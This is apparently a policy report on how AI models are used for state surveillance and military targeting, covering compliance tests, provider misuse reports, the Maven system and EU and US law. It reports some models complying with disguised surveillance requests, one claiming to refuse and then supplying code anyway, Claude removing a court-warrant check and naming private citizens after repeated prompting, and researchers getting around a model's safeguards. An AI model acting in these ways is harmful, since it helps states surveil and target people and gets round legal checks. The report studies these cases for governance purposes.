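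Better targeting may also spare civilians. A model that reads every report could detect a school that a tired analyst would miss, and an army whose supplier refuses to help may turn to a worse tool. But the effect on civilians also depends on how many attacks the army carries out. If a model halves the number of mistakes per attack and the army carries out three times as many attacks, total mistakes rise by half. A model may also be less accurate in war than in tests. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model trained on forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert, and warn that commanders may defer to faulty advice. A developer or army that believes a model will save civilians can present its evidence in a review.

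The hardest objection is that "coercive" depends on who judges. A ministry may call a march a riot when the marchers call it a peaceful protest. Amodei's rule for democracies, as The Decoder reports it, is to use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", but somebody still has to decide which uses would do that. Facts that an outsider can check make the judgement easier, though they don't replace it. A reviewer can call a system coercive without deciding whether a protest was justified if the system selects people because they attended the protest or belong to an ethnic group, no independent court approves the searches, and people can't find out about a match and appeal.

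### Ability, use or user?

An ability trigger depends on what the model can do. OpenAI's thresholds for bioweapons and hacking are examples. Developers can test for an ability before release, so the trigger works for both hosted and downloadable models, and users can't avoid it by lying about their plans. It works badly for abilities that every useful model has. A trigger for "can find a person in a picture" would apply to nearly every vision model. A narrower trigger might work, such as one based on the share of anonymous accounts that an agent can unmask at a given cost and error rate, but it would cover only part of what a surveillance system does.

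A use trigger depends on what someone does with the model. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose one for military systems that need machine learning to function, in a way that brings risks such as misidentified targets or failure in unfamiliar places. The learned part must also contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without human oversight. The proposal would therefore cover the targeting summaries. Many definitions of autonomous weapons require full autonomy and so would leave the summaries out. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object that such strict thresholds exclude most systems now in use. Some weapons can also switch between human and automatic control during a mission.

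Use triggers fit the harm most closely, but they work only if someone knows about the use. The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know how it is used, so a use trigger for such a model would have to bind the army or police force that adopts it. Companies can also combine use triggers with triggers based on a model's abilities. OpenAI tests for bioweapons ability before release but handles persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

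A user trigger depends on who the customer is, such as an army or an interior ministry. It is the easiest trigger to apply to a hosted model, because the provider can check a customer's name against a list. But it also covers a lot of harmless work. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain et al., 2026) includes "credible military integration" among its thresholds for a veto, which, read broadly, could cover an army hospital's appointment system. A user trigger would also miss a private employer that monitors its staff for signs of union organising.

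For a hosted model, the most workable trigger depends on both who the user is and what they want to do. A police force that wants help with translation would need no extra review, but one that wants to trace people across cameras would. A contractor would have to name its final customer. For a downloadable model, the developer has to decide whether to add governance before it knows any of the users. It can test the model's abilities and ask which customers it would have reviewed or refused if it had only hosted the model. If those include interior ministries that want to trace protesters, the developer should assume that some of them will download the files.

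## What is known about the use of released models in surveillance and targeting?

Mali's state intelligence service has a surveillance platform that runs on a language model installed on its own machines. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a consultant built the platform with Claude, and Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account did not affect the finished product. Such direct evidence is rare, and most public knowledge comes from researchers who asked models for help and from providers who searched their own records. Neither group can usually see what a user did with the help.

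### What models do when asked

In the most detailed test, by Hussain and Vincent, ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. They used the public website without logging in between 2 March and 17 May 2026 and opened a new session for each request, so they saw what a first-time visitor would see. The full set of 110 requests covers seven categories: physical infrastructure such as cameras, surveillance code, the targeting of individuals, guesses about private facts such as health or immigration status, disinformation and censorship, automated monitoring, and systems that combine several of these.

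ChatGPT was most helpful with the combined systems (it answered 11 of 12 requests) and least helpful with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). If danger is the measure, it should have been least helpful with the combined systems, because a system that joins face recognition to social scoring can do more harm than either part alone. Hussain and Vincent infer that ChatGPT did not account for how the risks add up. They may be right, but 12 requests is a small sample.

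The disguised requests succeeded slightly more often, in 40 of 55 cases, but the two halves of the study used requests for different things, so the difference doesn't measure how much disguising a request helps. Of those 40 answers, 35 neither mentioned law or ethics nor suggested a less intrusive alternative. In four further cases, ChatGPT said it was refusing and then supplied code for a narrower version of the request. Two automated scoring tools rated all four as harmless overall, so a developer relying on such tools would have missed these responses.

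The study covers only one system, and Hussain and Vincent ran each request once in its original form, although a chatbot can refuse a request one day and answer it the next. One person judged the answers, and two AI models that judged them separately agreed with that person between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time. OpenAI does not disclose which model version serves the website, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Hussain and Vincent also developed the requests by trial and error on ChatGPT, another reason not to treat the 60% success rate as typical.

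The study also doesn't compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search. Hussain and Vincent accept that much of what ChatGPT told them is probably available in manuals and forums. They argue that ChatGPT adds something by gathering the material in one conversation and fitting it to the user's situation, and that this would help a state with little technical capacity more than a skilled surveillance engineer. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it, so the marginal risk (the harm a model adds to what people can already do) is unknown.

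### Why other tests found more refusals

For *SocialHarmBench*, Pandey, Le and colleagues (2025) wrote 585 requests for political harms, 98 of them about surveillance, and tested eight models on them. Claude Sonnet 4 complied with 6% of the surveillance requests and GPT-4o with 16%. Five smaller open-weight models complied with between 22% and 36%. The overall scores are harder to trust, because the open-weight model Mistral-7B has an overall score of 27.7%, which is lower than its score in any of the seven categories and so cannot be their average.

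GPT-4o's 16% is far below the 60% that Hussain and Vincent found for ChatGPT. The scoring method doesn't explain the difference, because when Hussain and Vincent ran one of Pandey and colleagues' automated scorers on their own results, it counted 57% of the answers to plain requests as harmful. The difference in models may explain some of the gap, but the choice of requests probably explains more. Pandey and colleagues left out anything that could plausibly be innocent, while Hussain and Vincent included ordinary technical jobs such as designing a face recognition system for many cameras. A real interior ministry would have little reason to send a clearly harmful request when an ordinary technical one would do.

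*The Dictatorship Eval*, a test by the political scientist Hall, supports this explanation. In March 2026 Hall put 138 scenarios to five models at six levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request for help with an authoritarian project, while Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But all five models complied almost every time when the task was routine maintenance of software plainly built for repression, such as fixing a bug in a social credit database.

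Hall used AI models as judges and had not yet checked their scores against human ratings. Some of the maintenance tasks were small enough for any programmer to do, so the result is better evidence of what models fail to detect than of how much they help. Hall adds that the test cannot show what someone inside a government or an AI company could obtain through special access. This limitation matters for surveillance and targeting because a government may have negotiated a version of the model that refuses fewer requests.

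### How good the help is

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) reports tests of the company's own models and several open-weight models from Chinese developers. In one test, the models had to work out which accounts on different platforms belonged to the same person. A typical case contained about 37,000 words of posts, which would take an analyst two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes.

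Another test measured how well models could locate 6,000 public photographs with the location data removed. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km and placed 24% of the photographs within 1 km of the right place. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had a median error of 385 km but still placed 17% within 1 km. The share placed within 1 km is more worrying than the median error if someone is hunting a particular person, because people post many photographs and a pursuer needs only a few good guesses. The pursuer would still have to work out which guesses were good.

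The models did less well with text. Anthropic gave them a week of old, anonymised tweets from each of 1,697 people and asked where each person lived. At least one of six models reliably placed 135 of them within 1 km of home, though Anthropic thinks 23 of those were mostly lucky guesses. Most of the other 112 had named a street, a venue or a university hall in their tweets. The open-weight models performed about as well as Anthropic's cheaper model, Sonnet 5. They were much further behind at writing flight software for simulated attack drones, where Claude Opus 5's software hit the target in 20% of 540 launches and Kimi K3's in 1.6%.

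Anthropic acknowledges that it did not measure how much the models add to what an actor could do without them, and that the account-matching test used invented posts. The company competes with the developers of Kimi K3 and uses the results to argue for keeping advanced chips from authoritarian states. But its own models were the most capable in the tests, so the results are not very flattering to it.

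### What providers caught people doing

The two largest sources on attempted use are OpenAI and Anthropic, which investigate suspicious accounts and publish some of what they find. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (February 2025) describes a group of accounts, probably from China. The operators used ChatGPT to polish sales pitches for a tool that would read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. According to the pitches, it would find calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and pass them to the Chinese authorities. One operator also had ChatGPT debug what appeared to be the tool's code.

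The code most often specified a different model for the reading, a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, which the operators could run themselves. OpenAI could close the accounts but could not see whether, where or how anyone ran the tool. It also could not verify the claims in the sales pitches, which the seller had reason to exaggerate. The case is good evidence that somebody wanted such a tool and got help with it, but weak evidence that anyone ever used it to watch protesters.

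OpenAI later reported more attempts of this kind in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025). Some accounts that appeared to be linked to Chinese government entities had asked for proposals for large systems to monitor social media. OpenAI judged these uses to be "individual rather than institutional", which could mean an official was trying out an idea. A February 2026 update under the same title added that a single operation may use several AI models at different stages.

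Anthropic's September 2026 report is more detailed, and some of its cases went well beyond a proposal. The table gives the furthest stage Anthropic describes for six of them.

| User, as Anthropic judges it | What Claude did | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial surveillance vendor | Sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf by place, group and politics | Pilot; no sign of later stages against real targets |
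| Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Designed and wrote a national interception platform | Deployed with a local model |
| Two Iranian security units | Wrote a browser extension that harvested identities; analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition accounts | In use |
| Chinese municipal cyber police | Ran a daily pipeline of reports on politically sensitive posts | In use until the ban |
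| Iran-linked military user | Compiled handbooks for targeting US naval forces | Handbooks written; later use unknown |
| Chinese military researcher | Wrote software that ranks radars and missile sites for attack | Twelve versions of a simulation |

The Malian platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records it uses, and Anthropic found that the consultant had designed the platform to get around that requirement. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. The software design therefore shows a state evading its own law, and a reviewer who saw it could have objected on that ground without taking a view on Malian politics.

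Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that the Chinese government used Claude to pick possible targets for what officials call "control", which can include coercive questioning. Anthropic's original account is fuller and leaves the government's role less certain. According to Anthropic, Claude first refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens. Anthropic links this work to a police academy student, so the list may have been an operational plan or something closer to coursework. Nothing public shows what happened to the ten people. The municipal police unit's daily reports, which Anthropic treats as a separate operation, are stronger evidence of routine state use.

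Claude's refusals were inconsistent, which matches the test results. It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but helped with many of their requests for surveillance software. None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most capable models. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. He also said that some users moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards got in their way.

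### The attempt to target US naval forces

The Iran-linked military user worked entirely from public information. Claude helped build software that identified and tracked naval positions, and the user gathered the names of US personnel from captions on published military photographs. The handbooks also drew on the transponder codes of ships and aircraft, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, and a list of websites that expose naval movements. Separately, the user had Claude catalogue known security flaws in the satellite terminals and other equipment that ships carry.

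This is military targeting support, because its purpose was to recommend what to attack. The news agency IANS, in *Iran-linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026), reports Anthropic's statement that it is unclear whether any specific Iranian operation used the material. The handbooks may also have been less useful than they sound, because navies know that their ships broadcast their positions in peacetime and can switch the transponders off. Claude mainly saved the operators the labour of collecting and sorting the information.

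The same account also designed parts of a domestic surveillance platform for Iranian state systems. The platform combined licence plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. One customer can evidently want both surveillance and targeting, so a provider that looked for only one might have missed part of what this user was doing.

Two other cases involve models that no provider could switch off. In the first, a Chinese researcher connected a model running on an internal network to software that ranked radars and missile sites. The software's default scenario became 12 targets in Taiwan. In the second, a small team of Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones, each of which would carry a small language model. Their design let the drones choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested it in simulation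 and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that the swarm flew.

Providers' reports need to be interpreted carefully. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable cases and that they are not typical. Only the provider holds the logs, so outsiders can't check the selection or the attribution. The reports also cover only users who broke the rules, so a military customer with a contract would not appear in them, even if it used the model to find many targets.

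### Maven, Lavender and Gospel

Maven is the main reported case of a large language model in a working targeting system. The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven with Google in 2017 to recognise objects in drone footage, and Google's contract ended in 2019 after staff protests. The data company Palantir builds the current version, the Maven Smart System. In the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran in 2026, the US military used advanced AI to help strike 1,000 targets, according to a Washington Post report reprinted by The News International as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026).

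Claude's exact role is less clear. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". According to the Post's account, as summarised in Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, the system into which Claude is integrated suggests targets, tracks logistics and summarises intelligence. It is unclear from that account which of these three tasks Claude performs and which are handled by Palantir's other software.

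Many outlets reported that the Pentagon used Claude, but the reports rely on few sources. Reuters had one, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Iran* (2026). George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) mentions two unnamed sources and notes that the Pentagon had not clarified how it used the model. Some of these sources may be the same people. The number of targets also doesn't measure Claude's contribution, because armies draw up target lists long before a war starts.

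Uncertainty about the role of language models matters most for a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Hussain and Vincent cite investigations reporting that Maven had incorporated a language model to search and summarise intelligence reports, but they add that the extent of its use remains unclear. The model's presence in the system does not show that its output put the school on a target list, or that a better summary would have taken it off.

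It is reasonable to conclude that the US military used Claude in a system that supports targeting, and that nobody outside government can say how much difference it made. The limits Anthropic was seeking from the Pentagon at the time would not have covered the reported use, because they concerned fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans, not models that suggest targets for an officer to approve.

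Writers on military AI often mention Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems alongside Maven. Both reportedly use AI to generate very long lists of targets for a human operator to approve. As Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge, they were not foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers release for many uses. They are therefore evidence of what an army may do with automated target lists, but not evidence that a released model has produced one. Peter Asaro, a scholar who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told Scientific American that such systems automate targeting even though they fall outside the strict definition of an autonomous weapon. The magazine also raised the question of whether Claude could be doing something similar on classified networks, which can't be determined from public information.

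### Could developers have predicted these uses?

Surveillance was a predictable use of image-reading models well before anyone released one as capable as today's. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), a later version of which appeared in Nature as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (2025), examined research papers on computer vision, the field that teaches computers to interpret images, and the patents that cited them. Most of these documents enabled the targeting of human bodies or body parts. Authors often obscured this, for example by writing about "objects" that included people. The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s.

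Companies patent many things they never build, and a citation doesn't prove that the inventor needed the paper. A developer therefore can't use the study to predict that a particular ministry will use a particular model. But the study does show that moving from research to surveillance was common, including among ordinary institutions and not just a few rogue companies. A developer of a model like Heron could not plausibly claim to be surprised if police used it to track people.

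Weidinger and colleagues gave an even more direct warning about text models. Their taxonomy of language-model risks, which appeared before ChatGPT and which Hussain and Vincent used as the basis for their categories, included the risk that such models could make mass surveillance and censorship cheaper. Klein's description of what Anthropic found in 2026 is nearly the same. Protesters at Google had given a similar warning about targeting several years earlier. Nobody could have predicted details such as which consultant in which country would remove which warrant check, so a review before release has to work without them.

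### What offline and classified use hides

Most known cases were discovered because someone used a hosted model. OpenAI learned that a protest-monitoring tool would run on Llama only because the operator brought the code to ChatGPT for debugging. If the operator had debugged it with a downloaded model, neither OpenAI nor Meta would have had anything to find. Reported Chinese military work with Llama became public through the researchers' own papers, which is not a reliable way to detect such use.

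A count of published cases can't show whether hosted or downloadable models contribute more to surveillance. Anthropic's report gives the impression that security services favour Claude, partly because Anthropic looked for such use. The report also includes many users from China, Iran and Russia, where Anthropic does not offer its service, so any use there already breaks its rules.

Another group of users is hard to study because their work is classified. An army's hosted model may produce detailed logs, but the people who can read them are usually forbidden to discuss them, so journalists have to depend on unnamed officials. Errors are harder to find than successes, because officials have less reason to mention a bad summary than a fast campaign. Relatives of someone killed in a strike would have to learn that a model was involved before they could ask what it got wrong.

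## Which laws already restrict models by their use?

Some laws apply to an AI model because of what it can do, others because of how it is used or who the user works for. The European Union's AI Act applies mostly according to how AI is used, and it bans several kinds of AI surveillance. Export controls depend more on the customer and the destination. The United States set up a review of powerful models in 2026, but the trigger is a model's hacking ability. None of these laws does much to restrict a government's own intelligence agencies and military.

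### The AI Act's bans and its high-risk list

The AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, and several concern surveillance. Companies and police forces may not build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or camera footage. They may not predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, or sort people by their faces to infer their politics, religion, race or sexual orientation. The Act also bans harmful forms of social scoring, as well as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools unless it serves a medical or safety purpose. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

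The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or another specific and imminent threat to life, and to locate suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. National law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, normally in advance. European police could therefore scan a railway station for a missing ten-year-old, but not a whole city all year for people who had attended protests.

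Searches of stored footage fall under lighter rules. Recognising faces in old recordings is a "high-risk" use, which is legal but comes with duties for the provider and the user. The same list covers border control, courts, hiring, exam marking and several kinds of police profiling. Police who search recordings for a suspect's face will generally have to request approval from a court or similar authority within 48 hours. Each search will also need a link to a crime, a threat of one, or a particular missing person. This last rule would prohibit much coercive surveillance, but lawmakers have postponed it until December 2027 along with the other duties for the listed uses.

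Even then, police might avoid the rule by describing clothes instead of faces. Heron could follow a man in a red coat from camera to camera without comparing any biometric data. The search might still count as profiling, which European data protection law defines to include analysis of a person's movements. A court would probably have to settle the question.

### Duties that depend on the model

One part of the AI Act applies before anyone has put a model to a particular use. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers who publish weights under an open licence are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not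 from these duties.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not reach copies of a model that have already been downloaded. The Commission is unlikely to begin with surveillance or targeting, since neither is among the four risks that every signatory of the code of practice must assess.

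### The military and national security exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a contractor. Constantin (2026) points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that a European developer that refused to support a military use could rely only on its contract, because no regulator could intervene.

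The exclusion covers only systems used solely for military or national security purposes. If an intelligence service shares a search tool with the ordinary police, the Act applies to the police's use of it. A general-purpose model also keeps its systemic-risk duties when an army is one of its customers. But the Act does not apply at all to a tool that only ranks targets for artillery, or to surveillance of dissidents if a government can sustain the claim that it concerns national security alone.

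The legal reasons for the exclusion are that the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states and that the laws of war already regulate attacks. But the exclusion means that a journalist under surveillance by her own country's intelligence service would have to rely on national courts and human rights law.

### How export controls work

Export controls give a government some influence over what foreign armies and police forces can buy. An exporter in the United States works through roughly these questions:

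1. Do the rules cover the item at all?
2. Does the item appear on the control list, which describes goods, software and technology by their technical features?
3. Which country is it going to?
4. Who will use it, and for what?

Under what lawyers call a catch-all rule, the answer to the last question can make a licence necessary even if the item is not on the list. American exporters need a licence to supply certain items to armies in countries such as China, and to supply any item under US jurisdiction to those countries' military intelligence services. The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. In 2019 it added the camera maker Hikvision and several Chinese face recognition companies because of repression in Xinjiang. The Entity List can therefore restrict surveillance by naming the user, but it needs constant updating.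 S&P Global (2026) reported in July that the department had added nobody to it since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

EU export law has a catch-all for "cyber-surveillance items", meaning products specially designed for covertly monitoring people through data from information and telecommunication systems. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have told it that the buyer may use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. If an exporter discovers such a purpose through its own checks, it must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

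This rule considers both a product's design and its use, and the design part excludes most general-purpose models, including Heron, which nobody specially designed for covert surveillance. A European contractor who turned Heron into a tool for tracing people across a foreign ministry's cameras might need a licence to export the tool. Under Commission guidelines from 2024, software for recognising faces in stored video could qualify. If the ministry's own technicians built the same tool from downloaded weights, there would be no exporter to stop.

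### Why released models usually escaped

American export rules do not cover technology or software that its owner has published, which normally includes anything on a public website that people may freely pass on. The rules therefore do not cover openly downloadable weights. A January 2025 rule on AI models would have controlled the weights of the most capable closed models, but not published weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. A developer who gives weights only to vetted users has probably not published them in this sense, so restricting access can subject a developer to more export regulation than releasing the weights publicly.

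The EU's control list has a similar exemption for software in the public domain. It is less clear how the EU's catch-all rule for surveillance tools would treat a free download, because a developer who uploads a file to a public site has no particular customer to check.

Export controls did not cover hosted models either, because customers send requests over the internet and never receive the software. Commerce had long advised companies that such remote access was not an export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies relied on three official opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Until June 2026, a foreign security service could therefore use either a hosted model or one that anyone could download.

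### The June 2026 executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this caused alarm in Washington and helped persuade the White House, which had rejected most AI safety rules, to back some of them.

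President Trump signed the resulting order on 2 June. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs security agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government would choose together.

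The order does not mention surveillance of people or military targeting. Its other sections deal with defending government networks, finding and repairing software flaws, and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It also states that the section on new models does not authorise requiring a licence to release one.

### The controls on Mythos and Fable

Ten days later the Commerce Department blocked two models by other means. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and had given selected security partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security notes that Commerce had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

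The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

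Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But a model's ability had again alarmed officials. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

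Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it tested the same tasks on other models and that several less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but more than 80 security executives and experts supported its position in an open letter. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress from both parties also asked Lutnick whether comparable models remained unrestricted.

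Accounts differ on whether Anthropic ignored a warning. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. Both accounts could be true if different offices were involved.

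The Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, or access to one over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown points out that a bill then before Congress would have given the department explicit power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. If the new interpretation stands, the United States could require a licence before a foreign interior ministry uses any American-hosted model, but it would still have no such control over published weights.

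Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and promised to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) stresses that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick gave no criteria for bringing them back and no right of appeal.

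### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models for 26 June, but at the government's request it gave them only to a small group of partners. Quartz (2026) reports that two White House offices made the request, that the group had 20 members, and that chief executive Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". This restriction is purely a user trigger, but nobody outside the process knows what made a customer acceptable.

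OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but objected to the arrangement (Fortune, 2026). It said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders (Cybersecurity Dive). OpenAI released the models broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that did not come forward might expect the bureau to use those tools, so what the June order calls "voluntary" may not be entirely voluntary.

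### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly completed the framework by 1 August and chose not to publish it. Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its employees' access, store the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. The framework excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release.

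"National security risks" is broader than the "advanced cyber capabilities" in the June order. It could in principle include targeting by a foreign army, but there is no public evidence that reviewers look for this.

Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on safety grounds. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that publishing the weights is a business decision and should not excuse a developer from tests that its closed competitors must pass. One objection is that users can remove an open model's safeguards anyway. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, for example by fine-tuning it. This reply understates the difference, because the provider of a hosted model can monitor the fine-tuning and stop it. A better reply is that review before release matters more when the release can't be reversed.

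The other objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on a file that has spread around the world. MacCarthy answers that most people get open-weight models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on large cloud services, both of which American law can regulate. Enforcing a ban through these services would inconvenience fraudsters and small companies but do little to stop an interior ministry with its own data centre.

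Efforts to make the framework public have failed so far. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for its release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it on 1 September. On 30 October the government refused to hand over any of the 30 records it had found, on grounds that included national security and confidential business information. The official index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by early November.

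### Should a president have this power?

A government may have good reason to stop a release quickly. Someone with a strong hacking model could attack a hospital on the day the model came out, while Congress can take years to pass a law. The government may also know about weaknesses in power or banking systems that it cannot reveal to a developer. Even Anthropic, while complying under protest, wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, criticises the administration severely but also accepts that the executive may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It recommends that Congress attach conditions to that power, including disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

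It is reasonable for the NSA to keep its hacking test questions secret. If it published them, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn which attacks worry the agency most. But these risks don't explain why the public can't know who takes part, what the rules require or how a company can contest a decision.

Secret rules also favour some companies over others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that have read the framework are large, while open-source developers were largely left out. Two Democratic senators have asked officials how much the industry influenced the framework. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives its own party, but not the other, early access to a model before an election. There is no evidence that this has happened, but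 under the present rules an outsider could not find out.

A more immediate difficulty is that some observers suspected the Mythos and Fable controls were retaliation, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need approval from other departments. He may well have been right about the risk, but without published criteria it is hard to distinguish a sound decision from a vindictive one. The independence of the evaluators is also in doubt. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were informally reporting to a White House office.

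These problems would grow if the review covered surveillance and targeting. The NSA does not want criminals to hack American hospitals, but it conducts surveillance itself, and the military buys targeting tools. The administration has also moved to protect its own use of AI from developers. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* describes a June memorandum that requires commercial vendors to get the government's approval before they disable or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. This restriction on developers depends on who uses the system.

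### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A formal group of experts has met since 2017. In 2023 the governments asked it to draft elements of an international instrument and report to the treaty's 2026 review conference.

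That mandate left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty, and even a treaty would not bind countries that refused to join. Any such rules would probably not cover summaries for a human targeting team, because the talks concern weapons that attack without a further human decision.

The laws of war already apply to military uses of AI models. Commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters whether or not a model advised them, and treaties require many countries to check that new weapons and methods of warfare are lawful before using them. These duties fall on governments, and a developer may never learn how a government has carried them out.

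The table shows how far each body of law covers the candidate uses as of December 2026. US export rules do not cover published weights, and according to reports, neither does the US review.

| Use | EU AI Act | Export controls | US review of new models | Other law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive surveillance | Bans some forms; limits on searching stored footage start in December 2027; excludes purely national security uses | EU licence for some specially designed products; US licence to supply listed organisations | Not a known trigger | Human rights law binds governments |
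| Military targeting support | Excluded if the system is exclusively military | US licence for some foreign armies and military intelligence services | Not a known trigger | Laws of war apply to the attack |
| Autonomous weapons | Excluded if exclusively military | As for targeting; finished weapons also need arms export licences | Not a known trigger | Laws of war; no UN treaty specific to these weapons |
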